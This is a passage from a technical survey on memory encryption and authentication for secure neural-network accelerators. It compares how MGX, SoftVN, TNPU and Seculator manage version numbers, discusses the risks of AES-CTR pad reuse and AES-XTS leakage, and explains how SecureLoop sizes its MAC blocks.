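The kernel can also build the version number from the layer's position in the network, without keeping a running count for each layer. In the 2020 version of MGX, the version number is a count of inputs followed by an 8-bit layer number. The third layer's output for the fifth input gets the pair (5, 3). A layer that writes its output k times gets k layer numbers.

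Recurrent networks, which apply the same layers at each step of a sequence, fit this scheme once the compiler unrolls the loop into a chain of layers. But a sequence of 100 steps through three layers needs at least 300 layer numbers, more than 8 bits can represent.

### Training

Training needs three sets of version numbers, VN_F for features, VN_W for weights and VN_G for gradients. For example, in a three-layer network that writes each tensor once, the input has version number f, the weights have w, and the last gradient of the previous iteration had g.

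| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, layer 1 | input (f), weights (w) | x1 (f+1) |
| Forward, layer 2 | x1 (f+1), weights (w) | x2 (f+2) |
| Forward, layer 3 | x2 (f+2), weights (w) | x3 (f+3) |
| Loss | x3 (f+3) | gradient of x3 (g+1) |
| Backward, layer 3 | gradient of x3 (g+1), x2 (f+2), weights (w) | gradient of x2 (g+2), weights (w+1) |
| Backward, layer 2 | gradient of x2 (g+2), x1 (f+1), weights (w) | gradient of x1 (g+3), weights (w+1) |
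| Backward, layer 1 | gradient of x1 (g+3), input (f), weights (w) | weights (w+1) |

The backward pass only reads the feature maps, so VN_F stays the same. Every weight is updated exactly once per iteration, so one version number is enough for all the network's weights. Partway through the backward pass, some layers have weights at w+1 and others are still at w. The kernel can handle this by incrementing VN_W only at the end of the pass.

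When layers write their gradients several times, the kernel adds up the number of writes as it does for features, but goes through the layers in backward order. In a residual block, the backward pass copies the gradient to both branches where the forward pass added them, and adds the branches' gradients where the forward pass split.

The 2020 version of MGX, like GuardNN, gave each gradient the same version number as its feature map and relied on the two having different addresses. The 2022 version uses a separate VN_G and a marker for the type of data, so it no longer depends on the addresses being different.

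### The 128-bit counter

MGX feeds AES a 128-bit counter for each 16-byte block of memory:

```
| address of the block | data type | VN_F, VN_W or VN_G |
|       64 bits        |  2 bits   |      62 bits        |
```

The two type bits are part of the 64-bit version number. Weights have the code 01, and features and gradients have 00 and 10.

Without these bits, two kinds of data could end up with the same pad. Suppose the accelerator writes a weight of 45 to some address with VN_W = 5. Later the compiler reuses the address for a feature map, and VN_F also happens to be 5. The address and number are the same, so the pad is too. If the new feature value is zero, which is common after ReLU, the attacker sees:

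```
weight:    00101101 XOR 10110100 = 10011001
feature:   00000000 XOR 10110100 = 10110100
XOR of the two ciphertexts       = 00101101 = 45
```

The attacker has recovered the weight exactly. With the type bits, only one of the two counters contains 01, so AES produces unrelated pads.

The 2020 version of MGX describes no type bits. It numbers weights with a plain count and features with the input count followed by the 8-bit layer number. Version number 259 could therefore belong to the 259th version of the weights or to layer 3's output for input 1 (256 + 3 = 259). If both were written to the same address, the pads would repeat.

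Nagarajan, Gupta and Krishnaswamy's *Compiler-Assisted Memory Encryption for Embedded Processors* describes an earlier design that deals with the same problem on small embedded processors. The compiler assigns counters to a program's store instructions and to the loads that usually read the results. Each counter has its own fixed prefix because two counters can reach the same value and be used for writes to the same address. The design also stores every counter value in DRAM with the data. If the compiler picked the wrong counter for a load, the processor uses the stored value and loses only some time. MGX has no stored copy, so its kernel has to produce the correct value every time.

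### On-chip storage and overflow

The simplest MGX kernel stores one 8-byte version number for each layer's output and one for all the weights. A network of 127 layers needs 128 version numbers, or 1,024 bytes, which is the 1 KB that Hua and colleagues report. Training adds a version number for each layer's gradients and brings the total to about 2 KB. The kernel can save space by storing version numbers only for feature maps that later layers still need, or by deriving the version numbers from the input count and the layer number.

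The numbers are also large enough to last. Hua and colleagues calculate that an accelerator processing 1,000 inputs a second through 1,000 layers could run for 0.28 million years before a 64-bit number overflows. Numbering 1,000 layers takes 10 bits. The result depends on how many of the other 54 bits count inputs:

| Type bits | Bits for the input count | Time to overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 0.57 million years |
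| 1 | 53 | 0.285 million years |
| 2 | 52 | 0.14 million years |

The published figure thus matches one type bit, as in GuardNN, rather than the two in MGX's layout. The difference does not matter in practice, because even if tiling made every layer write its output 16 times, the version numbers would still take about 8,900 years to overflow. After an overflow, MGX has to re-encrypt the memory with a new key.

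Restarts are a more realistic concern. MGX sets new keys at the start of each session, as GuardNN does, so the kernel can restart its version numbers at zero. But if a user runs two networks in one session, the second kernel has to continue from the first kernel's version numbers wherever it reuses that kernel's memory.

### The security argument and what it assumes

Hua and colleagues argue that MGX is as secure as the cryptography it uses. The encryption is ordinary AES-CTR, and its counter never repeats as long as the kernel follows the uniqueness rule.

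An attacker can try to defeat the integrity check by inserting new data, moving genuine data to another address, or restoring old data. Each attack requires a valid MAC for a combination of data, address and version number that the chip never produced, and the attacker can't compute one without the key. The attacker can't change the version number either, because the kernel computes it on the chip.

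Both halves of the argument assume that the kernel follows the rules, which Hua and colleagues state as a requirement but do not prove for any compiler. As they point out, users of a TEE already trust the software inside it, which could output a secret. MGX also requires them to trust that software not to cause pad reuse, which can result from a scheduling bug that seems unrelated to security. A badly written program cannot cause pad reuse in Intel's original SGX, because the hardware increments the version number on every write.

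Tile boundaries could cause such a bug. Suppose one tile occupies bytes 0 to 19 and the next occupies bytes 20 to 39. The kernel writes both with n+1, since they are different tiles. But bytes 16 to 31 form a single AES block that belongs partly to each. If the engine always encrypts whole blocks, it encrypts this one twice with the same pad:

```
first write:   end of tile 1 (4 bytes) + old contents (12 bytes)
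second write:  end of tile 1 (4 bytes) + start of tile 2 (12 bytes)
```

If the old contents were zeros, the XOR of the two ciphertexts reveals the first 12 bytes of tile 2, even though the network still computes the right answer. The compiler has to prevent this leak by aligning tiles with block boundaries.

Repeating a version number can also compromise integrity. Hua and colleagues propose using AES-GCM, a standard combination of counter-mode encryption and a MAC, to add MGX to an existing open-source accelerator. If AES-GCM uses the same counter for two different messages, an attacker may be able to work out the secret hash key and forge MACs.

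*Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents Seculor, a design that keeps its version numbers on the chip. Seculor increments the number each time a layer writes its complete set of partial sums to DRAM. Xuan and colleagues argue that a replayed block fails because its old number gives the wrong pad and the wrong MAC. This argument relies on the same assumption as the earlier work, that the number rises with every write.

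### SoftVN: version numbers from ordinary CPU software

Programs on CPUs can also supply version numbers. *SoftVN* (Umar, Hua and colleagues, 2022) extends an SGX-like processor so that software in an enclave provides the version numbers for its large arrays. The rest of the program keeps the general protection.

The main difficulty is that a CPU program does not control when its data reaches DRAM. A cache may evict a line that the program has only half filled and evict it again later, so one write in the program can become several writes to memory. SoftVN adds a 256-byte buffer next to each processor core to hold up to four 64-byte lines while the program fills them. When the program moves on to the next line, the buffer releases the finished one to the cache, and the hardware increments that line's version number. The cache may still write the line to DRAM more than once, but with the same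 data each time, so reusing the pad reveals nothing.

The program enters its numbers in a small hardware table, which has 16 entries. Each entry holds a range of addresses and the number for reading it. In simplified form, a function that adds array y to array x looks like this:

```
SetVN(0, y, size, VN_y)       # read y with VN_y
SetVN(1, x, size, VN_x)       # read x with VN_x
Map(0, 1)                     # collect writes to x in buffer slot 0
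for each i: x[i] = x[i] + y[i]
InvalidateVN(0)
InvalidateVN(1)
VN_x = VN_x + 1
```

The loop is unchanged. While it runs, the finished part of x has the version number VN_x + 1 and the rest still has VN_x, much like C1 and C2 in the matrix multiplication. The hardware records the program's progress so it can choose the right number if the program reads back data it has just written.

In a neural network example from Umar and colleagues, a matrix multiplication, a normalization, a scaling step and ReLU write to the same output array in turn, so the array's version number rises by four. The researchers adapted 28 neural network functions, adding an average of six lines of code to each.

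SoftVN also gives each enclave its own encryption key, because two enclaves might use the same version numbers. Its counter contains the program's virtual address instead of the physical address, because the operating system can move a page to another physical address while the virtual address stays the same.

Unlike MGX, SoftVN still stores version numbers and an integrity tree in DRAM. The processor needs a stored number when it evicts a line or moves a page, since the program doesn't supply one then. SoftVN saves time on reads, which no longer wait for the stored numbers and the tree. In simulations of 12 memory-intensive programs, the average slowdown fell from 42% to 6%.

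Before replacing a stored version number, the hardware checks that the new one is greater and raises an exception if it isn't, so a bug in the program cannot cause a repeated pad. If the program supplies a wrong number for a read, the MAC check normally fails. It can pass if the program supplies an old number just when an attacker has restored the matching old data. MGX has no stored version numbers to compare with, so it cannot check while it runs that each new number is greater.

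### Checking the numbers automatically

No one seems to have published a tool or machine-checked proof to verify that an accelerator's kernel never repeats a version number. In one relevant test, Hua and colleagues recorded the memory accesses of their video decoder in a simulation and verified that the decoder writes each location of the output buffer only once per frame.

Cryptography has a related method for nonces, which are values that a program must use only once. *On the usefulness of linear types for correct nonce use enforcement* (Ostertág, 2023) shows how the type system of the Rust programming language can make the compiler reject a program that uses a nonce twice. The method would need changes for version numbers, because a kernel can correctly use the same number for many addresses and for repeated reads. The type system would have to track each pair of address range and version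 number and allow only one write per pair.

Hardware designers can also check counters directly. *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026) describes a circuit that protects messages on a vehicle's internal network. An automated proof shows that the receiver accepts only counters within a fixed range above the last one, and that it builds the nonce from the accepted counter. The proof does not cover whether the sender ever repeats a counter, but separate simulations, including reboots and power failures, found no repeats. The tests also detected all 15 versions of the circuit with deliberate faults.

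A checker for neural network kernels could be fairly simple when the schedule is fixed. It would run the kernel without the arithmetic, list the memory operations and go through them in order:

```
write block b with number v:  require v > last[b], then set last[b] = v
read block b with number v:   require v = last[b]
```

The checker would need only the addresses, the version numbers and the order of operations. It would also catch the tile-boundary bug by working with whole AES blocks. Each run covers only one input, so the checker would have to verify that the features' version numbers for each new input are higher than those for the previous input. They will be higher if the input count occupies the high bits and the layer number never overflows into them.

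A user could run the checker on the exact kernel whose hash the accelerator signs. The user would then have to trust the checker, which could be a short program, instead of trusting the compiler to get the version numbers right.

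## Keeping version numbers in a table or generating them in a circuit

MGX's kernel calculates each version number when it needs one. TNPU looks the numbers up in a table, and Seculator generates them in a small circuit as tiles leave the chip. All three methods need at most a few kilobytes of storage, so storage hardly affects the choice. They differ more in which mistakes can cause a number to repeat and in how far the number must be sent to reach the accelerator.

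### TNPU's two kinds of memory

Lee and colleagues designed TNPU for chips like those in phones and cars, where the accelerator and the CPU share one DRAM. A 128 MB region of this DRAM, protected by the CPU's integrity tree, holds the version table, along with the code and other private data of the CPU's enclaves. (Shrivastava and Sarangi give the region's size as 128 KB, apparently by mistake.) The rest of the DRAM holds the tensors and has AES-XTS encryption and an 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes, but no tree.

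The untrusted operating system still manages the page tables, so it could try to map the accelerator's memory into another program or place two tensors on the same physical page. TNPU guards against this with a list, stored in the 128 MB region, of each physical page's owning enclave, virtual address and permissions. The hardware checks the list whenever the CPU or the accelerator needs an address translation that is not already cached.

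### Moving a tile in and out

TNPU's accelerator does not decide what to load. The application in the CPU enclave tells it, using one command to move a tile in, one to compute and one to move the result out. TNPU adds a version number to both move commands:

```
mvin (DRAM address, on-chip address, size, VN)
mvout(on-chip address, DRAM address, size, VN)
```

Before an `mvout`, the application adds one to the tile's version number in the table and passes the new number to the hardware. The hardware splits the tile into 64-byte blocks and computes a MAC for each from the data, the address and the version number. Before an `mvin`, the application reads the version number from the table and passes it unchanged. The hardware then recomputes the MAC of every block it fetches and aborts if one does not match. The application needs only one lookup per tile, even though a tile may contain thousands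 of blocks.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the table with part of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Four tensors, A, B, C and D, have version numbers 2, 6, 12 and 1. The next layer adds A and D and overwrites D with the sum, so D's version number rises to 2 and the other three don't change.

### Expanding and merging entries

When a tensor is too large for the on-chip memory, its tiles have different version numbers partway through a layer. TNPU handles this with two operations on the table. `expand` replaces the tensor's single entry with one entry per tile, and `merge` turns them back into one when the layer is finished.

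Take a multiplication C = A·B in which each matrix has 4×4 elements, cut into four tiles of 2×2. Every tile of C is the sum of two products, and the accelerator writes it to DRAM after each one:

| Step | Operation | C11 | C12 | C21 | C22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | `expand` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | C11 = A11·B11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | C11 = C11 + A12·B21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C12 = A11·B12 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
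| 4 | C12 = C12 + A12·B22 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | C21 = A21·B11 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | C21 = C21 + A22·B21 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | C22 = A21·B12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | C22 = C22 + A22·B22 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All four tiles end at 2, so `merge` leaves a single entry of 2 for C. If the network runs again with the same table, `expand` starts the tiles at 2 and they end at 4.

In the MGX example, the kernel wrote every tile once per round, so one number that rose after each round was enough. Here all the writes to C11 come before the first write to C12, so the tiles need separate entries, which allow any order of writes. `merge` works only if every tile has been written the same number of times. Matrix multiplication guarantees this, but if another layer updated its tiles unevenly, the software would have to keep the separate entries.

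### How large the table is

The table takes up 1.3 KB on average over the 14 networks that Lee and colleagues tested, and 7.5 KB for the largest, a transformer that occupies 75.6 MB. Intel's 56-bit numbers would take up about 8.3 MB for the same transformer. Most of the table comes from tiling, since Lee and colleagues' slides put the average at 0.14 KB if each tensor had a single number.

The version number is four bytes long in Lee and colleagues' diagram of the MAC, half as long as in MGX. If the accelerator wrote a tile twice per input and processed 1,000 inputs a second, it would run out of four-byte version numbers for that tile in about 25 days. The software would need to change the MAC key by then, or version numbers would repeat and old data would start to pass the check.

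Reusing memory can cause the same problem much sooner. The table has an entry for each tensor, but the MAC covers only the data, the address and the number. Suppose tensor X ends at number 2, and the compiler later gives its memory to tensor Y, which also ends at 2. An attacker who saved a block of X can put it back in place of Y's block at that address, and the MAC will match. A new tensor therefore has to start above the last number used at its addresses, and a table organized by tensor doesn't ensure this by itself.

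### Access from the CPU

The CPU enclave has to write the weights and inputs into tensor memory and read the result at the end. Ordinary loads and stores would go through the CPU's cache, where a line has no room for a version number, so the hardware would have no number to put into the MAC when the cache evicted the line.

TNPU therefore keeps tensors out of the CPU's caches and adds four instructions. `ts_write_byte` collects data in a 64-byte buffer beside the processor core, and `ts_write_block` sends the full buffer to DRAM with a version number. For reads, `ts_read_block` fetches a block into a second buffer and `ts_read_byte` reads from it.

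SoftVN kept the caches but also had to keep the tree, while Lee and colleagues gave up caching. They argue that a cache would help little because the CPU seldom touches tensors and streams through them when it does. This is reasonable if the whole network runs on the accelerator, but the lack of caching would slow an application more if it processes feature maps on the CPU between layers.

### What AES-XTS reveals about repeated data

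TNPU puts the version number only in the MAC, so its AES-XTS encryption produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address, as on Intel's servers.

In this example, a neural network on a TNPU chip processes images from a security camera. One 16-byte block in a feature map holds eight values that respond to people in the doorway, and ReLU sets all eight to zero when nobody is there. The next table compares AES-XTS with AES-CTR over four images. The bytes are invented, and the version numbers are for a tile that the accelerator writes twice per image.

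| Image | Feature values | AES-XTS ciphertext | Final VN | AES-CTR ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all zero | 7c 1e 93 ... | 2 | 4b 90 2d ... |
| 2 | all zero | 7c 1e 93 ... | 4 | e3 07 b8 ... |
| 3 | not zero | 25 d8 6a ... | 6 | 19 5f c4 ... |
| 4 | all zero | 7c 1e 93 ... | 8 | a6 c2 71 ... |

Someone recording the memory bus sees from the AES-XTS column that images 1, 2 and 4 gave the same result and image 3 did not. Since zeros are by far the most common values after ReLU, the observer can guess what the repeated ciphertext stands for, and could confirm the guess by walking past the camera a few times. With AES-CTR, all four ciphertexts look random because each write has its own pad.

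An observer learns less from weights, because they don't change during inference. But if the owner loads an updated model at the same addresses under the same key, the observer can see which blocks changed, and so perhaps which layers the owner retrained.

Attacks of this type work on real hardware. Wilke shows in a dissertation that watching how such repeating ciphertexts change reveals information about the data, and exploits this on AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel says that in the WireTap attack on its servers, researchers built a dictionary of such ciphertexts for data with few possible values. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice reports that the method now extends to DDR5 servers. None of these attacks targeted an accelerator, but a feature map full of zeros also has few possible values.

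Lee and colleagues list bus snooping among the attacks that TNPU stops, and they claim that TNPU is as secure as a counter tree over the whole memory. This overstates its confidentiality, because a snooper can tell which writes were equal under TNPU but not under their baseline, which encrypts with counters.

AES-XTS does have a practical advantage in their setting, because one encryption engine can serve all the memory outside the small region, whether the CPU, a graphics processor or the accelerator is using it. Decryption doesn't need a version number, and a scheduling bug can't repeat a pad because AES-XTS doesn't use pads.

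Most accelerator designs still use AES-CTR. *SeDA* (2025) gives several reasons besides speed, including that the same AES hardware can encrypt and decrypt. Xuan and colleagues also use AES-CTR in Seculor. TNPU could switch to it without changing its commands, because `mvin` and `mvout` already deliver the version number before the data. The software would then have to follow the uniqueness rule as strictly as an MGX kernel does.

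A compromise is to mix the version number into AES-XTS along with the address. Equal data would then produce a different ciphertext on every write, and accidentally repeating a version number would reveal only whether the two blocks were equal. But decryption still could not start until the data arrived.

### Seculator's write patterns

Seculator uses AES-CTR and keeps no table of version numbers. Shrivastava and Sarangi published a second version of the design in 2023 as *Securator*. *Securator* examines the sequence of version numbers of the tiles leaving the accelerator's on-chip buffer. Because a layer is a set of nested loops, these numbers form a regular pattern that a short expression can describe.

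In these expressions, 1^3 means that the number 1 occurs three times in a row. The general form is:

```
[1^a, 2^a, ... c^a]^b
```

The pattern counts from 1 to *c*, with each number appearing *a* times in a row, and the full count runs *b* times. The three values *a*, *b* and *c* describe the whole sequence.

Suppose a convolution layer has two input channels and three output channels, and software cuts each channel into a left and a right half. The on-chip buffer can hold one output tile at a time. The loops run in this order:

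```
for each half (left, right):
    for each input channel (1, 2):
        for each output channel (1, 2, 3):
            add the input's contribution to the output tile
            write the output tile to DRAM
```

The accelerator makes 12 writes:

| Writes | Half | Input channel | Output channels | Version numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | left | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4–6 | left | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
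| 7–9 | right | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 10–12 | right | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |

The version numbers for writes follow the pattern [1^3, 2^3]^2, or (3, 2, 2) for short. Within the layer, the accelerator reads back only unfinished tiles, so the version numbers for reads follow the pattern [1^3]^2. The next layer reads all six finished tiles with version number 2.

The same layer gives other patterns if the loops run in another order:

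| Loop order, outermost first | Write pattern | Values (a, c, b) | Reads of partial sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| half, input, output | [1^3, 2^3]^2 | (3, 2, 2) | [1^3]^2 |
| input, half, output | [1^6, 2^6] | (6, 2, 1) | [1^6] |
| half, output, input | [1^6] | (6, 1, 1) | none |

In the last row, the accelerator finishes each output tile before writing it, so each tile needs only one version number. Larger layers differ only in the values. If a layer has 64 output channels and the accelerator writes 16 at a time, each group of 16 counts as one write, so the innermost loop contributes a factor of 4 instead of 64.

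### The circuit that emits the numbers

Three nested counters are enough to turn the three values back into a sequence:

```
repeat b times:
    for v = 1 to c:
        repeat a times:
            use v for the next write
```

Shrivastava and Sarangi report that their version number generator would take up 40 square micrometers on an 8-nanometer chip, about 1% of the area they give for AES encryption. It needs a few registers and no access to DRAM. The same circuit design also lets Seculator check a whole layer with one MAC.

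The numbers start again from 1 in every layer and in every repetition of the pattern. In MGX this would repeat pads as soon as two layers shared an address. Seculator avoids it by putting other information into the AES input in place of the address:

```
AES input = feature map ID || layer ID || VN || block's position in the feature map
key       = chip's secret ID || random number for this run
```

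In the example, the left and right halves both use the numbers 1 and 2, but their blocks have different positions in the feature map. Two layers can also use the same memory, because their layer IDs differ.

This AES input doesn't include a count of the images or other inputs that the network processes. If the accelerator handled two images under one key, the first output tile of layer 3 would get the same pad both times. Shrivastava and Sarangi generate a new key for each execution, which is safe if an execution means a single input. But the same key protects the weights, so the system would have to re-encrypt all of them for every image (138 million in VGG16, one of their test networks). A service that keeps its weights in DRAM would do better with a separate key for features, or with an input count like the one in MGX and GuardNN.

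### When the pattern does not match the writes

The pattern assigns numbers to writes in sequence without identifying the tile, so the accelerator must make its writes in exactly the planned order. If, in the example above, it delays the third write and sends output channel 1's second partial sum first, that write takes the third number in the sequence, which is still 1. Output channel 1 has then used the number 1 twice, and the pad repeats. In MGX, reordering writes within a round is harmless because the number belongs to the tensor.

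A wrong set of values is just as dangerous, and Shrivastava and Sarangi's own tables seem to contain one. For a matrix multiplication R = P·Q, both versions of the paper list a loop order with the shared dimension of P and Q outermost, then the columns of R, then its rows. With two tiles in each dimension, the accelerator writes all four tiles of R once and then all four again:

```
tile written:      R11 R21 R12 R22   R11 R21 R12 R22
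printed pattern:    1   1   2   2     1   1   2   2
correct pattern:    1   1   1   1     2   2   2   2
```

The printed pattern gives every tile the same number both times, so all four pads repeat. It would be correct if the loop over columns came first, so the error may be in the printed loop order rather than the circuit. A test run would reveal this mistake, since the accelerator would read R12 and R22 back with the wrong number, but by then it would already have written data encrypted with the repeated pads to DRAM. It is safest to calculate the three values from the loops the accelerator will actually run, then compare the sequence with a list of its writes before loading any private data. A checker like the one for MGX kernels could do this.

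In the 2023 version of the design, the user, rather than the host CPU, supplies the three values over a secure channel, which makes it clearer whom to trust. Shrivastava and Sarangi also built a prototype on a programmable chip. The user runs a program that derives the values for each layer from the planned order of memory accesses and stores them as a dummy first layer of the network. The accelerator skips this layer and passes its contents to the security hardware. The code on the host CPU needed no changes. The prototype had no way to raise an alarm when a check fails.

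### Which layers the patterns cover

For convolutions, Shrivastava and Sarangi cover the three usual ways of saving memory traffic:

- **Input reuse** keeps an input tile on the chip until it has contributed to every output. It causes repeated writes of partial sums, as in the first two loop orders above.
- **Weight reuse** does the same with a tile of weights. Depending on the loop order, it either writes partial sums or finishes each output first.
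- **Output reuse** keeps an output tile on the chip until it is complete, so every version number is 1.

The same expressions describe deconvolutions, which image generators use, and the matrix multiplications in transformers. Pooling layers, which shrink a feature map by combining neighboring values, write each output once. Shrivastava and Sarangi also cover image preparation, including steps that merge the color channels into one or more outputs.

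They leave out rarer combinations of these methods, partly because the tool they used to plan memory accesses could not simulate them. The design covers inference but not training, and it can't handle memory accesses that depend on the data, as in dynamic pruning.

One set of values can't describe every fixed schedule. If a layer wrote two of its tiles three times and the others once, the sequence would not fit the general form. The compiler would then have to split the layer into parts, each with its own values, or choose a more regular schedule.

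### Choosing a program, a table or a circuit

Shrivastava and Sarangi object to the work of reading TNPU's table from the CPU's protected memory, not to the table's size. This objection is fairly weak on a shared chip, because the CPU software has to issue every `mvin` and `mvout` anyway, and a 1.3 KB table should mostly stay in the CPU's cache.

The case for generating version numbers in a circuit is stronger when the accelerator is on a separate card. In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues simulated language models on such a card and found that communicating with the CPU about security data took about 40% of text generation time. In their simulation, the accelerator sends its security checks to the CPU. Lee and colleagues, who designed TNPU, never proposed this for a separate card. The figure is a reason not to move TNPU to a separate card unchanged, but it is weak evidence about TNPU on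 the chip it was designed for.

The table's main advantage is that it tracks the writes that actually happen. If the library routine that issues `mvout` also increments the entry, an extra write gets a new version number even when the compiler did not plan for it. This works regardless of the order of the tiles or the choices the application makes at run time. However, the software has to take care when tensors share memory, and the table itself needs protection, which TNPU provides with the CPU's integrity tree.

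A circuit suits an accelerator that runs a whole layer from a single command, has no processor of its own to calculate version numbers, and doesn't involve the CPU in each tile. It is also the easiest of the three to examine, because a reviewer can list every sequence it can produce. But it depends on regular loops and on writes that always happen in the same order.

A program is the most flexible choice if the accelerator already has a control processor. It can follow irregular schedules, and of the three designs only MGX supports training. The user has to trust the compiler more, though a checker can reduce how much trust is needed.

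For a new design on a separate card, a table in the accelerator's own memory looks better than any of these. The largest network needed a 7.5 KB table, which is under 2% of the 480 KB of on-chip memory in Lee and colleagues' smaller accelerator. The table would need no integrity tree or messages from the CPU. If the hardware incremented the entry on each write and software could only read it, a compiler bug could no longer cause a version number to be reused for the same tile. Indexing the table by address range instead of by tensor would extend this protection to memory that several tensors share.

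## Choosing how much data each authentication code covers

Once the chip computes its own version numbers, MACs are nearly all the protection data that remains in DRAM. The traffic they cause depends on the size of the authentication block, the data that one MAC covers. A block can be a single 64-byte line, a whole tile or something in between.

### The saving from larger blocks

An 8-byte MAC for every 64 bytes of data adds 8/64, or 12.5%, to memory traffic. For every 512 bytes, it adds only 1.6%. The full tag of AES-GCM is 16 bytes long and costs twice as much:

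| Block size | Extra traffic, 8-byte MAC | Extra traffic, 16-byte MAC |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 12.5% | 25% |
| 256 bytes | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 512 bytes | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 4 KB | 0.2% | 0.4% |

With 8-byte MACs, increasing the data each MAC covers from 64 to 512 bytes reduces overhead by 10.9 percentage points, while increasing it further to 4 KB reduces overhead by only another 1.4 points.

These figures assume that the accelerator uses every byte of each block it fetches. If it needs only part of a block, it still has to fetch the rest, because it can't recompute the MAC without the whole block. For a layer whose reads fit 64-byte blocks exactly, 512-byte blocks reduce traffic only if the unneeded data they fetch stays below about 11% of the data the layer uses.

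### When two layers divide the same data differently

A scheduler chooses tile sizes to suit each layer's arithmetic and the space on the chip. A layer may therefore read a feature map in tiles of a different shape from those the previous layer wrote.

Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *S2Loop*, give an example with a feature map of 12×12 positions. Layer 1 writes it in 4×4 tiles and layer 2 reads it in 6×6 tiles, so the boundaries fall in different places:

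```
layer 1 writes columns:  | 0 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 7 | 8 9 10 11 |
layer 2 reads columns:   | 0 1 2 3 4 5 | 6 7 8 9 10 11 |
```

To put this in bytes, suppose each position holds 16 one-byte channels and each MAC is 8 bytes long. The whole map is then 2,304 bytes. The table shows what layer 2 reads on top of that for several block shapes:

| Block (rows × columns) | Block size | MACs read | Unneeded data | Total extra | Share of the map |
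|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 16 bytes | 144 | 0 | 1,152 bytes | 50% |
| 2×2 | 64 bytes | 36 | 0 | 288 bytes | 12.5% |
| 1×4 | 64 bytes | 48 | 768 bytes | 1,152 bytes | 50% |
| 2×4 | 128 bytes | 24 | 768 bytes | 960 bytes | 42% |
| 4×4 | 256 bytes | 16 | 1,792 bytes | 1,920 bytes | 83% |

The 4×4 blocks match layer 1's tiles and need the fewest MACs, but they cause the most traffic. Each of layer 2's 6×6 tiles overlaps four blocks, so layer 2 fetches 64 positions to use 36. Compared with 2×2 blocks, 4×4 blocks reduce the MACs layer 1 writes from 288 bytes to 72, but layer 2 reads 1,632 more bytes.

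The amount of extra traffic depends on a block's shape as well as its size. The 2×2 and 1×4 blocks both hold 64 bytes, but the 1×4 blocks cause four times as much extra traffic because they cross the boundary between columns 5 and 6.

Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that the 512-byte blocks in a variant of GuardNN constrain the order in which the next layer reads, which is impractical when each layer moves its data differently. Strictly speaking, the next layer can still read in any order, but it must fetch unneeded data when that order fits the blocks poorly.

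Tiles can also overlap within one layer. A 3×3 convolution needs a border of one position around each output tile, so neighboring input tiles share a strip two positions wide. *SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2023) calls these strips halos. If each tile is one authentication block, a halo belongs to two blocks. The accelerator can store the strip twice, encrypting and authenticating each copy separately, or store it once and fetch the neighboring tile's whole block to check it. Accelerators that first convert a convolution into a matrix multiplication have no halos, because the conversion copies the shared values into each tile.

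The accelerator can also rehash the feature map between layers. It reads the finished map, checks it with the old MACs and computes new MACs for blocks that suit the next layer. In the 12×12 example, this requires reading all 2,304 bytes once more, which is more than the extra traffic in any row of the table.

With AES-GCM, rehashing also requires a new version number, because otherwise an old block and a longer new block that start at the same address would share a counter. The accelerator therefore has to re-encrypt the whole map and write it back.

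The choice is easier for weights during inference, because usually only one layer reads them, in tiles set by the schedule. One authentication code can therefore cover each weight tile, unless the accelerator must start computing before the whole tile arrives.

### SecureLoop's three steps

SecureLoop searches for a network's schedule and its authentication blocks together. It assumes the chip can compute version numbers without extra memory traffic, as MGX does.

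The first step looks for good schedules for each layer separately. It uses Timeloop, an existing tool that tries different tile sizes and loop orders and estimates the time and energy of each. Lee, Yan and colleagues change the energy cost and the bandwidth of off-chip memory that they give to Timeloop. All data from DRAM also goes through a cipher engine, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

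```
effective bandwidth = min(DRAM bandwidth, cipher bandwidth)
```

In SecureLoop's main experiments, DRAM delivers 64 bytes per cycle, but one cipher engine takes 11 cycles to process 16 bytes, or about 1.5 bytes per cycle. When the cipher engine limits throughput this way, a schedule that moves less data can be faster even if it would be slower on an unprotected chip. SecureLoop keeps the six best schedules for each layer.

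In the second step, SecureLoop chooses the blocks. For each layer and each type of data, it tries every feasible block size in each orientation. A horizontal block runs along a row and continues onto the next row if necessary, and a vertical block does the same with columns. For each candidate, SecureLoop counts the MACs and the unneeded elements that the accelerator would read.

Simulating every candidate would take too long, so Lee, Yan and colleagues count with modular arithmetic. Suppose one layer writes a tile that is *w* columns wide, and the next layer needs only the last *v* columns. If horizontal blocks hold *u* elements each, with *u* no larger than *w*, block number *k* starts in column L and ends in column R:

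```
L = (u·k) mod w
R = (u·k + u - 1) mod w
```

The next layer has to fetch the block in three cases:

```
L >= w - v                       it starts in the needed columns
R >= w - v                       it ends in the needed columns
L < w - v, R < w - v, R < L      it crosses them and ends in the next row
```

Counting the values of *k* that meet one of these conditions is a linear congruence problem. An extended form of Euclid's algorithm for finding greatest common divisors solves it quickly.

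Their example is a 30×30 tile of which the next layer needs the last 20 columns. With one-byte elements and 8-byte MACs, the counts come out as follows:

| Orientation | Elements per block | MACs read | Unneeded data | Total extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 5 | 120 | 0 | 960 bytes |
| Horizontal | 10 | 60 | 0 | 480 bytes |
| Horizontal | 15 | 60 | 300 bytes | 780 bytes |
| Horizontal | 30 | 30 | 300 bytes | 540 bytes |
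| Vertical | 300 | 2 | 0 | 16 bytes |
| Vertical | 900 (whole tile) | 1 | 300 bytes | 308 bytes |

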